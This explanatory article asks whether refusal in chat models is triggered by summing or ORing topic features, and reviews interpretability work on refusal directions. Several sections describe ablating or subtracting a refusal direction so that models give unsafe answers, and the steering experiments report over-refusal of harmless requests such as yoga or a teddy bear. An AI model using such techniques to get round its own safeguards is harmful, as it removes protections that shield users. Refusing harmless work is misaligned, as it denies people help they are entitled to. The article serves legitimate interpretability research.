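# Is refusal in language models triggered by adding up or ORing topic features such as sex, drugs and violence?

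## What is the hypothesis, and where did it come from?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Llama Chat how to make a bomb will usually get an apology, often with a short lecture. One hypothesis is that the model detects many separate topics in the text, such as sex, drugs and violence, and that these signals all feed one trigger for refusal. The trigger might add the signals up and fire when the total is large enough, or it might work like a logical OR and fire when any one of them is strong enough. The idea comes from a reader's comment under a December 2023 blog post.

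### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which doesn't train it to withhold a bomb recipe. It learns to refuse during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on examples of good conduct. The paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta fine-tuned the model family used in the December 2023 experiments.

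Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out bad answers. They varied the risk category, which is roughly the topic, and the "attack vector", which is the style of the trick (role play, misspelling, a false premise). The categories fell into three groups: illicit and criminal activities such as terrorism and human trafficking, hateful and harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The annotators also wrote safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators picked the safest of several answers, and Meta trained a second model to predict their choices, then trained the chat model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Meta also used context distillation, which meant putting a reminder such as "You are a safe and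 responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collecting the more careful answer, and training the model to give that answer without the reminder. Some reminders named the risk category and came with an answer template for it. An early version of the model wrote a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars when told to, but the model declined after safety RLHF.

Two things in this recipe make the hypothesis look natural. Meta organised its safety data by topic, so a rough detector for each topic would have been of some use to the model. The finished model also sometimes refused harmless requests that contained a word like "bomb", as one would expect if a single topic could trigger refusal. These false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05%) but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack"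 recipe. Neither point is evidence about the mechanism itself, since a model could learn one general notion of harm from the same data.

Refusal training has changed since then. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its output safe, whereas earlier training focused on whether to refuse the user's input. OpenAI's web page on the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a July 4th show or building explosives. The hypothesis is about models trained to refuse in the older way.

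### What researchers can see and change inside a model

Take the request "Tell me how to make a bomb." The model splits it into tokens and keeps a long vector of numbers at each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time; Llama-2-7b-chat, the model in the experiments below, has 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it (in slightly simplified form here):

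vector after layer ℓ = vector before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so researchers can examine what each component contributed.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads (32 per layer in this model), each of which copies information from some token positions to others. Heads can only copy information forward. The model writes its answer after the last token of the prompt, so anything it has computed about "bomb" must reach later positions to affect the answer. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately. It includes a nonlinear step, so it can do more than add. For example, it can output nothing until an input passes some level.

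A feature is a property of the input, or of what the model is about to do, that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in the residual stream. If Llama has a direction for weapons, the vector at "bomb" should extend far along it and the vector at "pie" hardly at all. This distance, called the projection, measures how strongly the feature is active. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

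Two kinds of features matter for refusal. A topic feature is active when the text concerns a subject such as weapons or drugs, whether or not the request is harmful. A harmfulness feature is active when the model represents a request as harmful, whatever the subject. A question about the history of the atomic bomb should activate a weapons feature but not a harmfulness feature.

Researchers commonly look for features in two ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on labeled activations to distinguish, for example, prompts about weapons from other prompts. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though later layers may never use it. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. One of these directions may turn out to respond to weapons.

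To find out whether a feature affects refusal, researchers have to intervene on the model. They can use ablation, which means removing a direction or silencing a head while the model processes the bomb request. If the model stops refusing, the ablated part was necessary for refusal. They can also steer the model by adding a direction to the residual stream while it processes a harmless request about pie. In activation patching, they copy an activation from the bomb run into the pie run. If the model then refuses to discuss pie, the copied activation was sufficient for refusal.

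Components that are sufficient for a behaviour are often not necessary for it. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. When a researcher removes one component, others may also compensate, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore hard to interpret.

### The December 2023 experiments

Andy Arditi and Oscar Balcells Obeso (2023) applied these tools to Llama-2-7b-chat in *Refusal mechanisms*. They did the work in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring programme, and posted it on the forum LessWrong as preliminary work.

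They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a {object}", with objects such as bomb, gun and virus on one side and pie, sandwich and teddy bear on the other. The fixed wording meant that harmful and harmless prompts differed only in the object. As a measure of refusal they took the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each candidate for the next token, at the end of the prompt:

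refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

This score is a proxy. Most of the refusals they printed begin with "I cannot fulfill your request", and none begins with "Sorry". Still, the score separated the two sets of prompts cleanly.

They then patched the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one token position at a time. Patching at the object in early layers raised the score, since it more or less turns "pie" into "bomb". Patching at the last position in late layers also raised it, since the output is nearly determined by then. They also found an unexpected effect at position 17, in layers 5 to 15. The token there is an opening square bracket, the first piece of the marker that closes the user's instruction, and it has no meaning of its own. When they patched in the activation from layer 9 at that position, the model still responded about pie but refused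 to explain how to make one, grouping it with "any other harmful or illegal item".

Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Six heads passed a threshold of 0.005 on the patching score. Copying only those six outputs at position 17 produced a partial refusal, in which the model agreed to help with a pie but not with one containing drugs or involving underage labour. Doubling the six outputs made the refusal explicit. The model then refused to help with a fishing rod (someone might fish without a licence), a quilt (it might be for a drug lord) and a teddy bear (one should not create living beings). These reasons weakly suggest that the heads carried a general signal to refuse, and that the model made up a reason to suit each object. One would not expect this if the heads had carried a specific topic such as weapons, although a handful of printed completions cannot settle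 the question.

To steer the model, the authors subtracted each head's mean output on harmless prompts from its mean output on harmful ones. The resulting directions were similar across the six heads, so the authors averaged them into one "refusal direction". Adding it at position 17 in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model start to comply with a request about biological weapons.

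A reader asked whether damping the heads would make the model answer harmful requests. Arditi replied that the authors had tried ablating the heads and, separately, replacing their outputs with those from a harmless prompt, but the model still refused strongly in both cases. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

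Subtracting the heads' direction stopped a refusal but ablating the heads did not, possibly because other components write along the same direction. Subtraction would then cancel their contribution too, while ablation removes only what the six heads wrote. Self-repair could also explain the difference. The subtraction result is not very firm, though, because the post gives only one example of it, and Arditi later wrote that subtracting a refusal direction at particular layers did not consistently get past refusal while keeping the text coherent.

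From all this Arditi and Balcells Obeso drew an account of refusal in three steps:

1. Early layers form a representation of the task, such as making a bomb.
2. Early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from that representation.
3. Middle-to-late layers use both to write the answer, and if the harmfulness feature is active, the answer is a refusal.

The patching and steering experiments act on the middle step and support it fairly well for the prompts tested. A later paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), reported a single direction behind refusal in 13 open chat models. The 2023 work was much narrower, covering one model and only refusals provoked by dangerous objects, and the authors said that other categories might work differently. They tried other prompt templates only in preliminary tests, where four heads recurred across all the templates.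 A small hobby project, *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, got mixed results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A plain difference vector could induce refusal in both. Steering with the heads' contributions failed on the smaller model and worked on the larger one only after scaling by a factor of more than 26.

The main gap in the data on how topics combine is that no prompt mixed two harmful topics. Each prompt named only one object, so the data can't show whether a second topic adds to the effect of the first.

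### The comment

The idea that refusal is triggered by a combination of features came from a reader of the post. The reader agreed with the second and third steps of the post's account and expected the trigger to work by "ORing or summing together a variety of other features", such as sex, drugs and harmfulness. Based on "sudden jumps" in one of the post's graphs, the reader guessed that the combination "might happen around layer 21", a few layers after the model computes harmfulness.

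The comment does not mention violence, though it obviously belongs with the other topics. It does mention harmfulness, which the authors treat as the one thing that leads to refusal. Taken literally, the comment makes harmfulness one input among several, so sex or drugs could trigger a refusal without it. A milder reading is that the topics feed into a general judgement of harm, and only that judgement causes refusal. The literal reading fits the wording better, but this was a passing remark, and I would not rely much on its exact phrasing.

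Another comment in the same thread applies a similar idea to the six heads, asking why the model would use six when one would do. The commenter suggested that the heads might stand for six subcategories of harmfulness, or for six overlapping concepts that together make a good classifier. The comment pictures them as six blurred spheres of different sizes in the space of meanings, which together cover an irregular region. If a request counts as harmful whenever it falls inside at least one sphere, that is an OR. The commenter also suggested that training could instead have encouraged redundancy for reliability. Another idea in the thread is that some heads implement exceptions, "UNLESS Y, OR Z", which would hold refusal back. The commenter presumed that some refusal-inhibiting heads exist, because some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing) work.

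The six-subcategories idea looks weak on the evidence in the post. The number six depends on the choice of threshold, and the same threshold picked out 11 heads in the Gemma replication. The heads' directions were similar to one another, which fits redundancy at least as well as specialisation. But this doesn't refute the idea, because a head that responds mainly to guns and another that responds mainly to viruses could both push the residual stream in much the same direction. The post doesn't break down the heads' outputs by object, which would tell the two explanations apart. It could also easily have missed heads that handle exceptions by suppressing refusal, because patching harmful activations into harmless runs is a way to find heads that promote it.

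### Three claims in one

The comment runs together three claims, and each could be true or false without settling the next.

The weakest claim is that the model has separate features for sex, drugs, violence and other topics upstream of the refusal trigger. Probes and SAEs can test this. It would be surprising if this were false, since tracking what a text is about helps a model predict it.

The claim that these features cause refusal needs separate evidence. Llama might represent that a request concerns drugs, yet refuse it only because of a harmfulness feature that the drugs feature does not influence. Testing the causal claim requires ablating or steering the topic feature itself and checking whether refusal changes, because a probe can read the topic accurately even if the feature has no effect on refusal.

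The most specific claim is that the features combine by a particular rule at a particular depth. The comment doesn't settle whether that rule is "ORing" or "summing". Under a sum, two weak signals can together pass the threshold, whereas an OR needs at least one signal that is strong enough alone. Telling the two rules apart takes requests or interventions that vary two topics at once. Finding the depth takes a method that can locate where the separate signals combine. The guess of layer 21 could be wrong even if the model does add up its topic features.

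## How would a sum, an OR and a single switch behave differently?

For many requests, summing the topics and ORing them give the same result, because a single strong topic triggers a refusal under either rule. The rules disagree in fewer cases, which are easier to find once the rules are written as formulas.

### The candidates as formulas

Let f₁ to fₙ be the strengths of the topic features, and r the internal signal that drives refusal. f₁ might be the projection of an activation onto a drugs direction, and f₂ its projection onto a violence direction. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) measured such a refusal signal in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, by projecting the layer 15 activation at the last token before the answer onto the refusal direction.

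A weighted sum with a threshold works like this:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, with refusal if r ≥ T

The weights set how much each topic counts, so a model could weigh explosives more heavily than alcohol.

A hard OR gives each topic its own threshold:

r = 1 if fᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one topic i, otherwise r = 0, with refusal if r = 1

A variant takes the maximum, r = max(w₁f₁, …, wₙfₙ), and compares it with T. If the thresholds match, both versions produce the same refusals, but the maximum also preserves the strength of the strongest topic.

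A soft OR deals in probabilities. A chat model samples its words at random and is sensitive to phrasing, so it may refuse a given kind of request only some of the time. If pᵢ is the chance that topic i alone would cause a refusal, then

P(refusal) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Statisticians call this a noisy OR. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* gives two conditions for it: each cause has some probability of being sufficient alone, and that probability does not depend on which other causes are present. If two topics each trigger refusal with probability 0.5, a prompt containing both is refused with probability 0.75. The second topic raises the rate because it is another chance to trigger refusal, even though no signals are added together. Perception researchers call the same effect probability summation. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* uses the term for an observer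 detecting an object by any one of several independent cues. A refusal rate that rises when a second topic appears therefore does not prove that the model adds up topic features.

The "single switch" in its purest form is a harmfulness feature that the model does not build from topics:

r = w·h, with refusal if r ≥ T

Here h is the strength of the harmfulness feature, which the model might compute from the act the user wants help with. Turning topic features up or down would not change r.

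Parallel routes have no shared r. One mechanism leads from drugs to refusal and another from violence to refusal, each with its own threshold. The model's behavior looks like an OR because any one route is enough to trigger refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether refusals of harmful, incomplete and unsupported requests rely on distinct mechanisms. Even separate routes have to produce the same opening words, such as "I cannot", so their effects converge at the output if not earlier, and two weak routes might still add up there.

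If all topics trigger refusal through a single direction r, then removing r would stop refusals on every topic and adding r would cause refusals, whether the model computes r by summing the topic features or by ORing them. Even strong evidence for a single refusal direction therefore cannot show which rule the model uses.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a hand-built OR with a bottleneck. Researchers made "condition vectors" for five categories: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health consultation and crime planning. They could then write a rule that adds the refusal vector if a prompt matches hate speech or legal opinions. Because the researchers wrote the OR themselves, this is not evidence that training produces one.

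### A worked example

Set all weights and thresholds to 1. The strengths below are invented.

| Request | Sum | Refusal under the sum? | Hard OR output | Refusal under the hard OR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs 1.4 | 1.4 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Sex 0.6, drugs 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Drugs 1.4, violence 1.4 | 2.8 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

A request for a methamphetamine recipe might look like the top row, where both rules lead to a refusal. The middle row could be a request for a love scene in which the couple share a joint. Neither topic is strong enough alone to trigger the hard OR, so that rule lets the request through, but the sum reaches 1.2 and leads to a refusal. The bottom row could be a request for a plan to rob a drug dealer at gunpoint. Both rules lead to a refusal here, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the internal signal, which is 2.8 under the sum and 1 under the hard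 OR.

A model that adds up topic features could also refuse a long text because it touches on many sensitive topics, even if each is faint. If a newspaper's front page touched on ten such topics at a strength of 0.1 each, the total would reach the threshold, and the model would refuse to summarise the page even though it would summarise any single story on it. The model could avoid this by ignoring faint topics, for example with a nonlinear step that outputs zero below some level.

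### A sum with a ceiling is an OR

ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Suppose that each topic feature is simply on (1) or off (0), and let s be the number of topics that are on. Now compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1):

- no topics: 0 − 0 = 0
- one topic: 1 − 0 = 1
- two topics: 2 − 1 = 1
- three topics: 3 − 2 = 1

The result is 1 whenever at least one topic is on, which is an OR, and two neurons are enough to compute it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) uses the same identity, which clips any number to the range from 0 to 1. It connects ReLU networks to a logic with truth values between 0 and 1, where min(1, x + y) acts as OR and max(0, x + y − 1) acts as AND. Llama's MLPs use a smoother nonlinear step than ReLU, so the function would probably have rounded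 corners in a real chat model, but the principle is the same.

Summing and ORing therefore overlap. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so an OR built this way contains a sum. The ceiling on the neuron's output turns that sum into an OR.

With graded strengths, the clipped sum matches the plain sum in some cases and the hard OR in others. In the love scene, strengths of 0.6 and 0.6 give min(1, 1.2) = 1, so the model refuses, as it would under the plain sum. In the robbery, strengths of 1.4 and 1.4 give min(1, 2.8) = 1, as they would under the hard OR.

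A sum with a threshold can give the same refusals as an OR, depending on its weights. If features are either on or off and each weight alone reaches the threshold, one topic is enough to trigger refusal under both rules. If every weight is 0.6 and the threshold is 1, the sum needs two topics. Researchers can therefore tell the rules apart only by using weak topics, to test whether small signals add up, or several strong ones, to test whether the signal keeps rising.

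Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that r is already saturated on prompts that the model refuses. If they are right, adding a second strong topic would barely move r under either a clipped sum or a hard OR, so only a test with weak topics could distinguish the two.

### The interaction contrast

A simple way to check for adding is to measure r in four conditions: with topic A and topic B, with A only, with B only, and with neither. The interaction contrast is

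I = r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither)

The last term adds the baseline back once, because the two middle terms subtract it twice. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* uses this contrast for pairs of disease risk factors, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses it for pairs of treatments.

If r is a pure sum, A raises it by the same amount whether or not B is present, so I is zero. If r is an OR and both topics are strong, the second adds nothing and I is negative. With the numbers from the worked example and a baseline of zero:

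| Rule for r | Two strong topics (1.4 each) | Two weak topics (0.6 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sum | 2.8 − 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 | 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Clipped sum | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Maximum | 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.4 | 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
| Hard OR | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |

If r is the refusal probability and nothing else causes refusal, the soft OR gives I = −p_A × p_B, which is −0.25 when p_A and p_B are both 0.5.

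A zero supports a sum only if each topic raises r when it appears alone. A hard OR also gives zero when the topics are too weak to make anything fire. A harmfulness feature that ignores topics gives zero too, because r is the same in all four conditions.

A small negative I is not decisive either, because rescaling alone could produce one in a model that adds its topics. Llama and Gemma rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it, so a strong second topic slightly shrinks the first.

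### Why counting refusals can mislead

Recording only whether the model refuses (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer) can change the sign of I, although it would be much easier than measuring the internal signal.

Under a pure sum, the true I is always zero, but the yes/no contrast changes with the strength of the topics even though the rule inside the model stays the same. With two weak topics, the model refuses only when both are present, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With two strong topics, it refuses in every condition except the empty one, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Under the clipped sum, the sign of I reverses for two weak topics, from −0.2 on the internal signal to +1 on the refusals.

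Averaging over many prompts smooths the numbers but does not remove the problem. Suppose the refusal rate follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−5(s − 1))), where s is the sum of the topic strengths. The model then refuses 12% of requests with one weak topic and 73% of those with two. It refuses 88% of requests with one strong topic and nearly all of those with two. A pure sum has again produced a nonzero I, about +0.5 for the weak pair and −0.75 for the strong pair.

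Geneticists face the same problem when they ask whether the effects of mutations add up. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* explains that when a hidden sum passes through a curve, each further contribution has a larger effect where the curve bends upward and a smaller effect where it flattens. *The geometry of G × E* proves that a curve bending only upward can create interactions of just one sign. An S-shaped refusal curve bends upward and then flattens, so it can create interactions of both signs.

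The flattening curve in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, F = 1 − exp(−λ), is the soft OR written differently. If each topic adds −ln(1 − pᵢ) to λ, then F = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The topics' contributions add up in λ but combine as a soft OR in F, so whether the rule is a sum or an OR depends on which quantity is supposed to add up.

However, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that no rescaling removes an interaction in which a factor's effect changes direction. Suppose mentioning a gun made refusal more likely in a request about a school but less likely in one about a museum. A pure sum passed through any rising curve could not produce this, because the gun feature would move the sum in the same direction in both requests.

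Hearing researchers face a similar question when they study how people detect two tones at once. *Merging the Psychophysical Function With Response Times for Auditory Detection* uses reaction times to distinguish separate channels that feed an OR gate from channels that are summed before the decision. Llama has no comparable reaction time, since every token passes through the same number of layers. But researchers can read its internal signal, which is probably a better measurement for this question.

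### Removing a topic

Ablating one input at a time can miss an OR. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a circuit in which C = A OR B. Corrupting only A has no effect on C, because B keeps it on, but restoring A in a corrupted run turns C back on. With an AND, corrupting either input turns C off, and restoring only one input isn't enough to turn it back on.

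*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind of gate to AND and OR, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute separately. The researchers removed one or two inputs to the same component in GPT-2 small while the model predicted which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did much more damage than removing one, and for AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. These results were partly to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the gates by how they responded to similar interventions.

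The six heads from 2023, which Arditi found sufficient but not necessary for refusal, fit the OR pattern, but the OR would be between components rather than topics. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that the components serve as backups for each other. An OR between topics would instead join components that detect different topics.

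Testing topics would require removing the drugs feature from a request that also involves violence. In the robbery example, r would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 under the sum and stay at 1 under the hard OR. The model would refuse in both cases, so distinguishing the sum from the OR again requires measuring the internal signal.

### "Unless" and "and"

Real refusal rules probably have exceptions. For example, a medical setting might inhibit refusal when a request mentions drugs. In a sum, the medical setting would be a negative term. If it contributes −0.6 and drugs contribute 1.4, the total is 0.8 and the model answers. Adding violence at 0.6 would bring the total back to 1.4, and the model would refuse. I remains zero for any pair of terms, including drugs and the medical setting.

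An OR can have an exception that acts as a veto. For example, drugs or violence might trigger refusal unless the setting is medical. Adding more topics in a medical setting would then make no difference. The exception could instead apply only to drugs, in which case strong violence would still trigger refusal even in a medical setting. With a veto, the contrast between drugs and the medical setting is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for two strong topics under an OR. The two cases differ in r(both), which is 0 under the veto and 1 under the OR.

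Refusal could also require both a topic and harmful intent. A question about how morphine relieves pain, for example, has the topic but not the intent. For on/off features, this AND gives an interaction between topic and intent of I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A sum gives the same +1 in yes/no refusal data if the two inputs trigger refusal only together, but it gives zero when I is measured on the internal signal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes ReLU networks that compute pairwise ANDs with shared neurons, so a model would not need a separate neuron for each topic-intent pair.

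Even if every topic leads to refusal only when the user seems to have malicious intent, the topics can still combine by an OR or a sum once that intent is present. A test that varies two topics should therefore hold intent fixed. Otherwise, a second topic could increase refusal by making the user sound more malicious, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the topics add up.

### What each candidate predicts

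The table uses thresholds and weights of 1, with strong topics at 1.4 and weak ones at 0.6. It shows what should happen when researchers change only the topic features. All candidates except parallel routes act through one shared signal r.

| Candidate | Refusal with one strong topic? | Refusal with two weak topics? | Effect of a second strong topic on r | I on the internal signal, two strong topics | Does removing one direction stop all refusals? |
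|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Yes | Yes | Rises from 1.4 to 2.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Clipped sum | Yes | Yes | Stays at 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Hard OR | Yes | No | Stays at 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Soft OR (r is a probability) | With probability p | More often than with either alone | Rises by less than the topic's effect alone | −p_A × p_B | Yes |
| Harmfulness feature not built from topics | No, unless h is already high | No, unless h is already high | None | 0 | Yes |
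| Parallel routes | Yes | No, unless weak effects add up at the output | No shared r | 0 within each route | No |
| Sum with "unless" terms | Yes, unless inhibitors bring r below 1 | Yes, unless inhibitors bring r below 1 | Rises by 1.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Hard OR of topics, and harmful intent | Only with intent | No | Stays at 1 with intent, 0 without | −1 with intent, 0 without | Yes |

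## Do all refused topics pass through one direction?

If every topic triggers refusal through the same internal signal, or direction, removing it should stop a model from refusing requests about hacking, sex and violence. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported roughly this result for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Later studies found several directions that influence refusal, but it is less clear whether these are separate mechanisms or parts of one.

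### The 2024 result

Arditi, Balcells Obeso and five co-authors first tried to trace the whole refusal circuit, component by component. They found the rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that previewed their paper. They then looked for features instead. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, and that the model writes in a "should refuse" mode once this feature is present.

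To find the feature they used difference in means, the same subtraction that the 2023 work had applied to single attention heads, but now on the whole residual stream. For each model they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Details that vary from one harmful request to the next, such as the weapon or the victim, tend to average out, leaving what the requests have in common.

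The researchers did this at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the answer, which gave them many candidate directions per model. They kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of harmful requests. It also had to cause refusals when added to harmless requests, and removing it had to barely change the model's output on them. They excluded candidates from the last layers because removing one might merely stop the model from writing the "I" in "I cannot".

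The main test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories: harassment and discrimination, hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice and government decision-making. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the direction throughout each model, refusals fell and unsafe answers appeared. When they added the direction on 100 harmless instructions, refusals rose. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

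This fits the idea that the six heads from 2023 were only some of the components that write along the direction.

Removing the direction worked less well on some models when they had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). On 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, the modified Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without a system prompt but only 23% with its standard one, which includes safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63% and 4%, while Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 75% and 79%. A response that isn't harmful isn't always a refusal, but these figures suggest that Llama 2 can follow a written instruction to refuse even without the usual direction.

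### What one direction implies about topics

A rough calculation shows why the result counts against a separate route for each topic. Suppose that ten topics each trigger refusal along their own direction, at right angles to the other nine, with a strength of 1. A difference in means over equal numbers of requests from all ten would point along the average of these directions. This average has a cosine of only 0.32 (1/√10) with each of them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Removing it would therefore lower each topic's signal by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9, and the model would refuse almost as often as before. A large drop in refusals makes more sense if the topics share a signal.

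However, the main results pool the ten categories. If one category made up a tenth of the requests, it could have kept its own route to refusal in some models without changing the total much. Drugs, one of the topics in the original comment, have no category of their own.

The forum post also points out that the first principal component, the axis along which activations vary most, is enough to separate harmful from harmless requests. It calls this strong evidence for a one-dimensional representation, which seems overstated. Half of the requests were harmful and half harmless, so this difference would probably be the largest source of variation even if the model also represented ten separate topics along axes with less variation.

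The researchers left open how the model computes the direction from the text, which is the step where topic signals would add up or pass through an OR. In Qwen 1.8B, they found that the eight heads that write most strongly to the direction at the end of the prompt normally attend to the user's instruction. These heads therefore carry information from the request to the place where the answer begins. They might carry separate topic signals, which would then add up in the residual stream, or a single signal, already computed, that the request is harmful. The researchers also made no claim about what the direction represents. They called it the refusal direction for convenience, and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could easily interpret.

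### Several directions and cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. They tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and removing them lowered the models' scores on a test of truthfulness by less.

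The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They took several directions at right angles to one another, whose mixtures with no negative weights form a cone. They optimised these directions to try to make every direction in the cone work as a refusal direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the cones gained dimensions, more of the directions inside them worked badly, especially in small models.

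A single sum can produce a cone of refusal directions, so a cone doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that features A and B lie at right angles and the model refuses when their strengths add up to at least 1.5. A harmful request activates each at a strength of 1, so the total is 2 and the model refuses.

- If a researcher removes A, the total falls to 1 and the model answers.
- Removing B has the same effect.
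- Removing the direction halfway between A and B brings the total to 0.
- Removing any other direction between A and B leaves a total between 0 and 1.

If a harmless request has a total of 0, adding a vector of length 1.5 along any of these directions brings the total to at least 1.5, so the model refuses. Every direction from A to B therefore passes both tests. These infinitely many directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model has only one sum and one threshold.

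### Why a right angle does not show independence

A change along one direction can cause a change along another, even if the two are at right angles. If a researcher removes direction A from an activation, its projection onto a perpendicular direction B is guaranteed to stay the same only at the point where the researcher intervenes. Later layers can still turn the change in A into a change in B.

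For example, suppose A and B both have a strength of 1 at layer 10, and a neuron in layer 12 responds to A by adding 0.8 to B, which brings B to 1.8. If a researcher removes A at layer 10, the neuron adds nothing and B stays at 1. A therefore contributes to B's strength even though the two directions are at right angles.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of influence in practice. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. When they ran the model on 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

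When they added this requirement to the search, they still found several directions that influenced refusal much more than random vectors did, though each tended to be weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals. Removing four stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone, and the gains shrank after that. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

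The independent directions are harder to reconcile with a single bottleneck than the cones are. If the difference-in-means direction were the only way to reach refusal, any other direction that affected refusal would have to do so by changing it. The independent directions affect refusal while leaving the difference-in-means direction almost unchanged. They may join it only in the last layers or at the output. The researchers checked for independence only at the last token position, so the directions may also act at other positions.

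The search did not sort harmful requests by subject, though, so its result gives no reason to think that one direction handles drugs and another violence. The search also optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which came from interventions with the difference-in-means direction. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

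Smaller projects have looked for separate refusal directions for different categories of harm. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum update on experiments with open models of about 9 billion parameters, reports two almost orthogonal directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. It notes that the experiments cannot yet prove that geometrically distinct components are causally distinct. Being able to steer a model along each direction separately would not show that the two directions lead to refusal by separate routes.

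### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison so far, using 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests in the set and 32 benign ones.

Six sets concerned safety or content policy. One came from WildGuardMix, a general collection of safety prompts, and four came from SorryBench: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. The sixth was the safety category of CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not simply comply. CoCoNot also supplied four sets with no harmful content, one each for requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed an ability the model lacks, or treated the model as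 a person. The last set came from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution.

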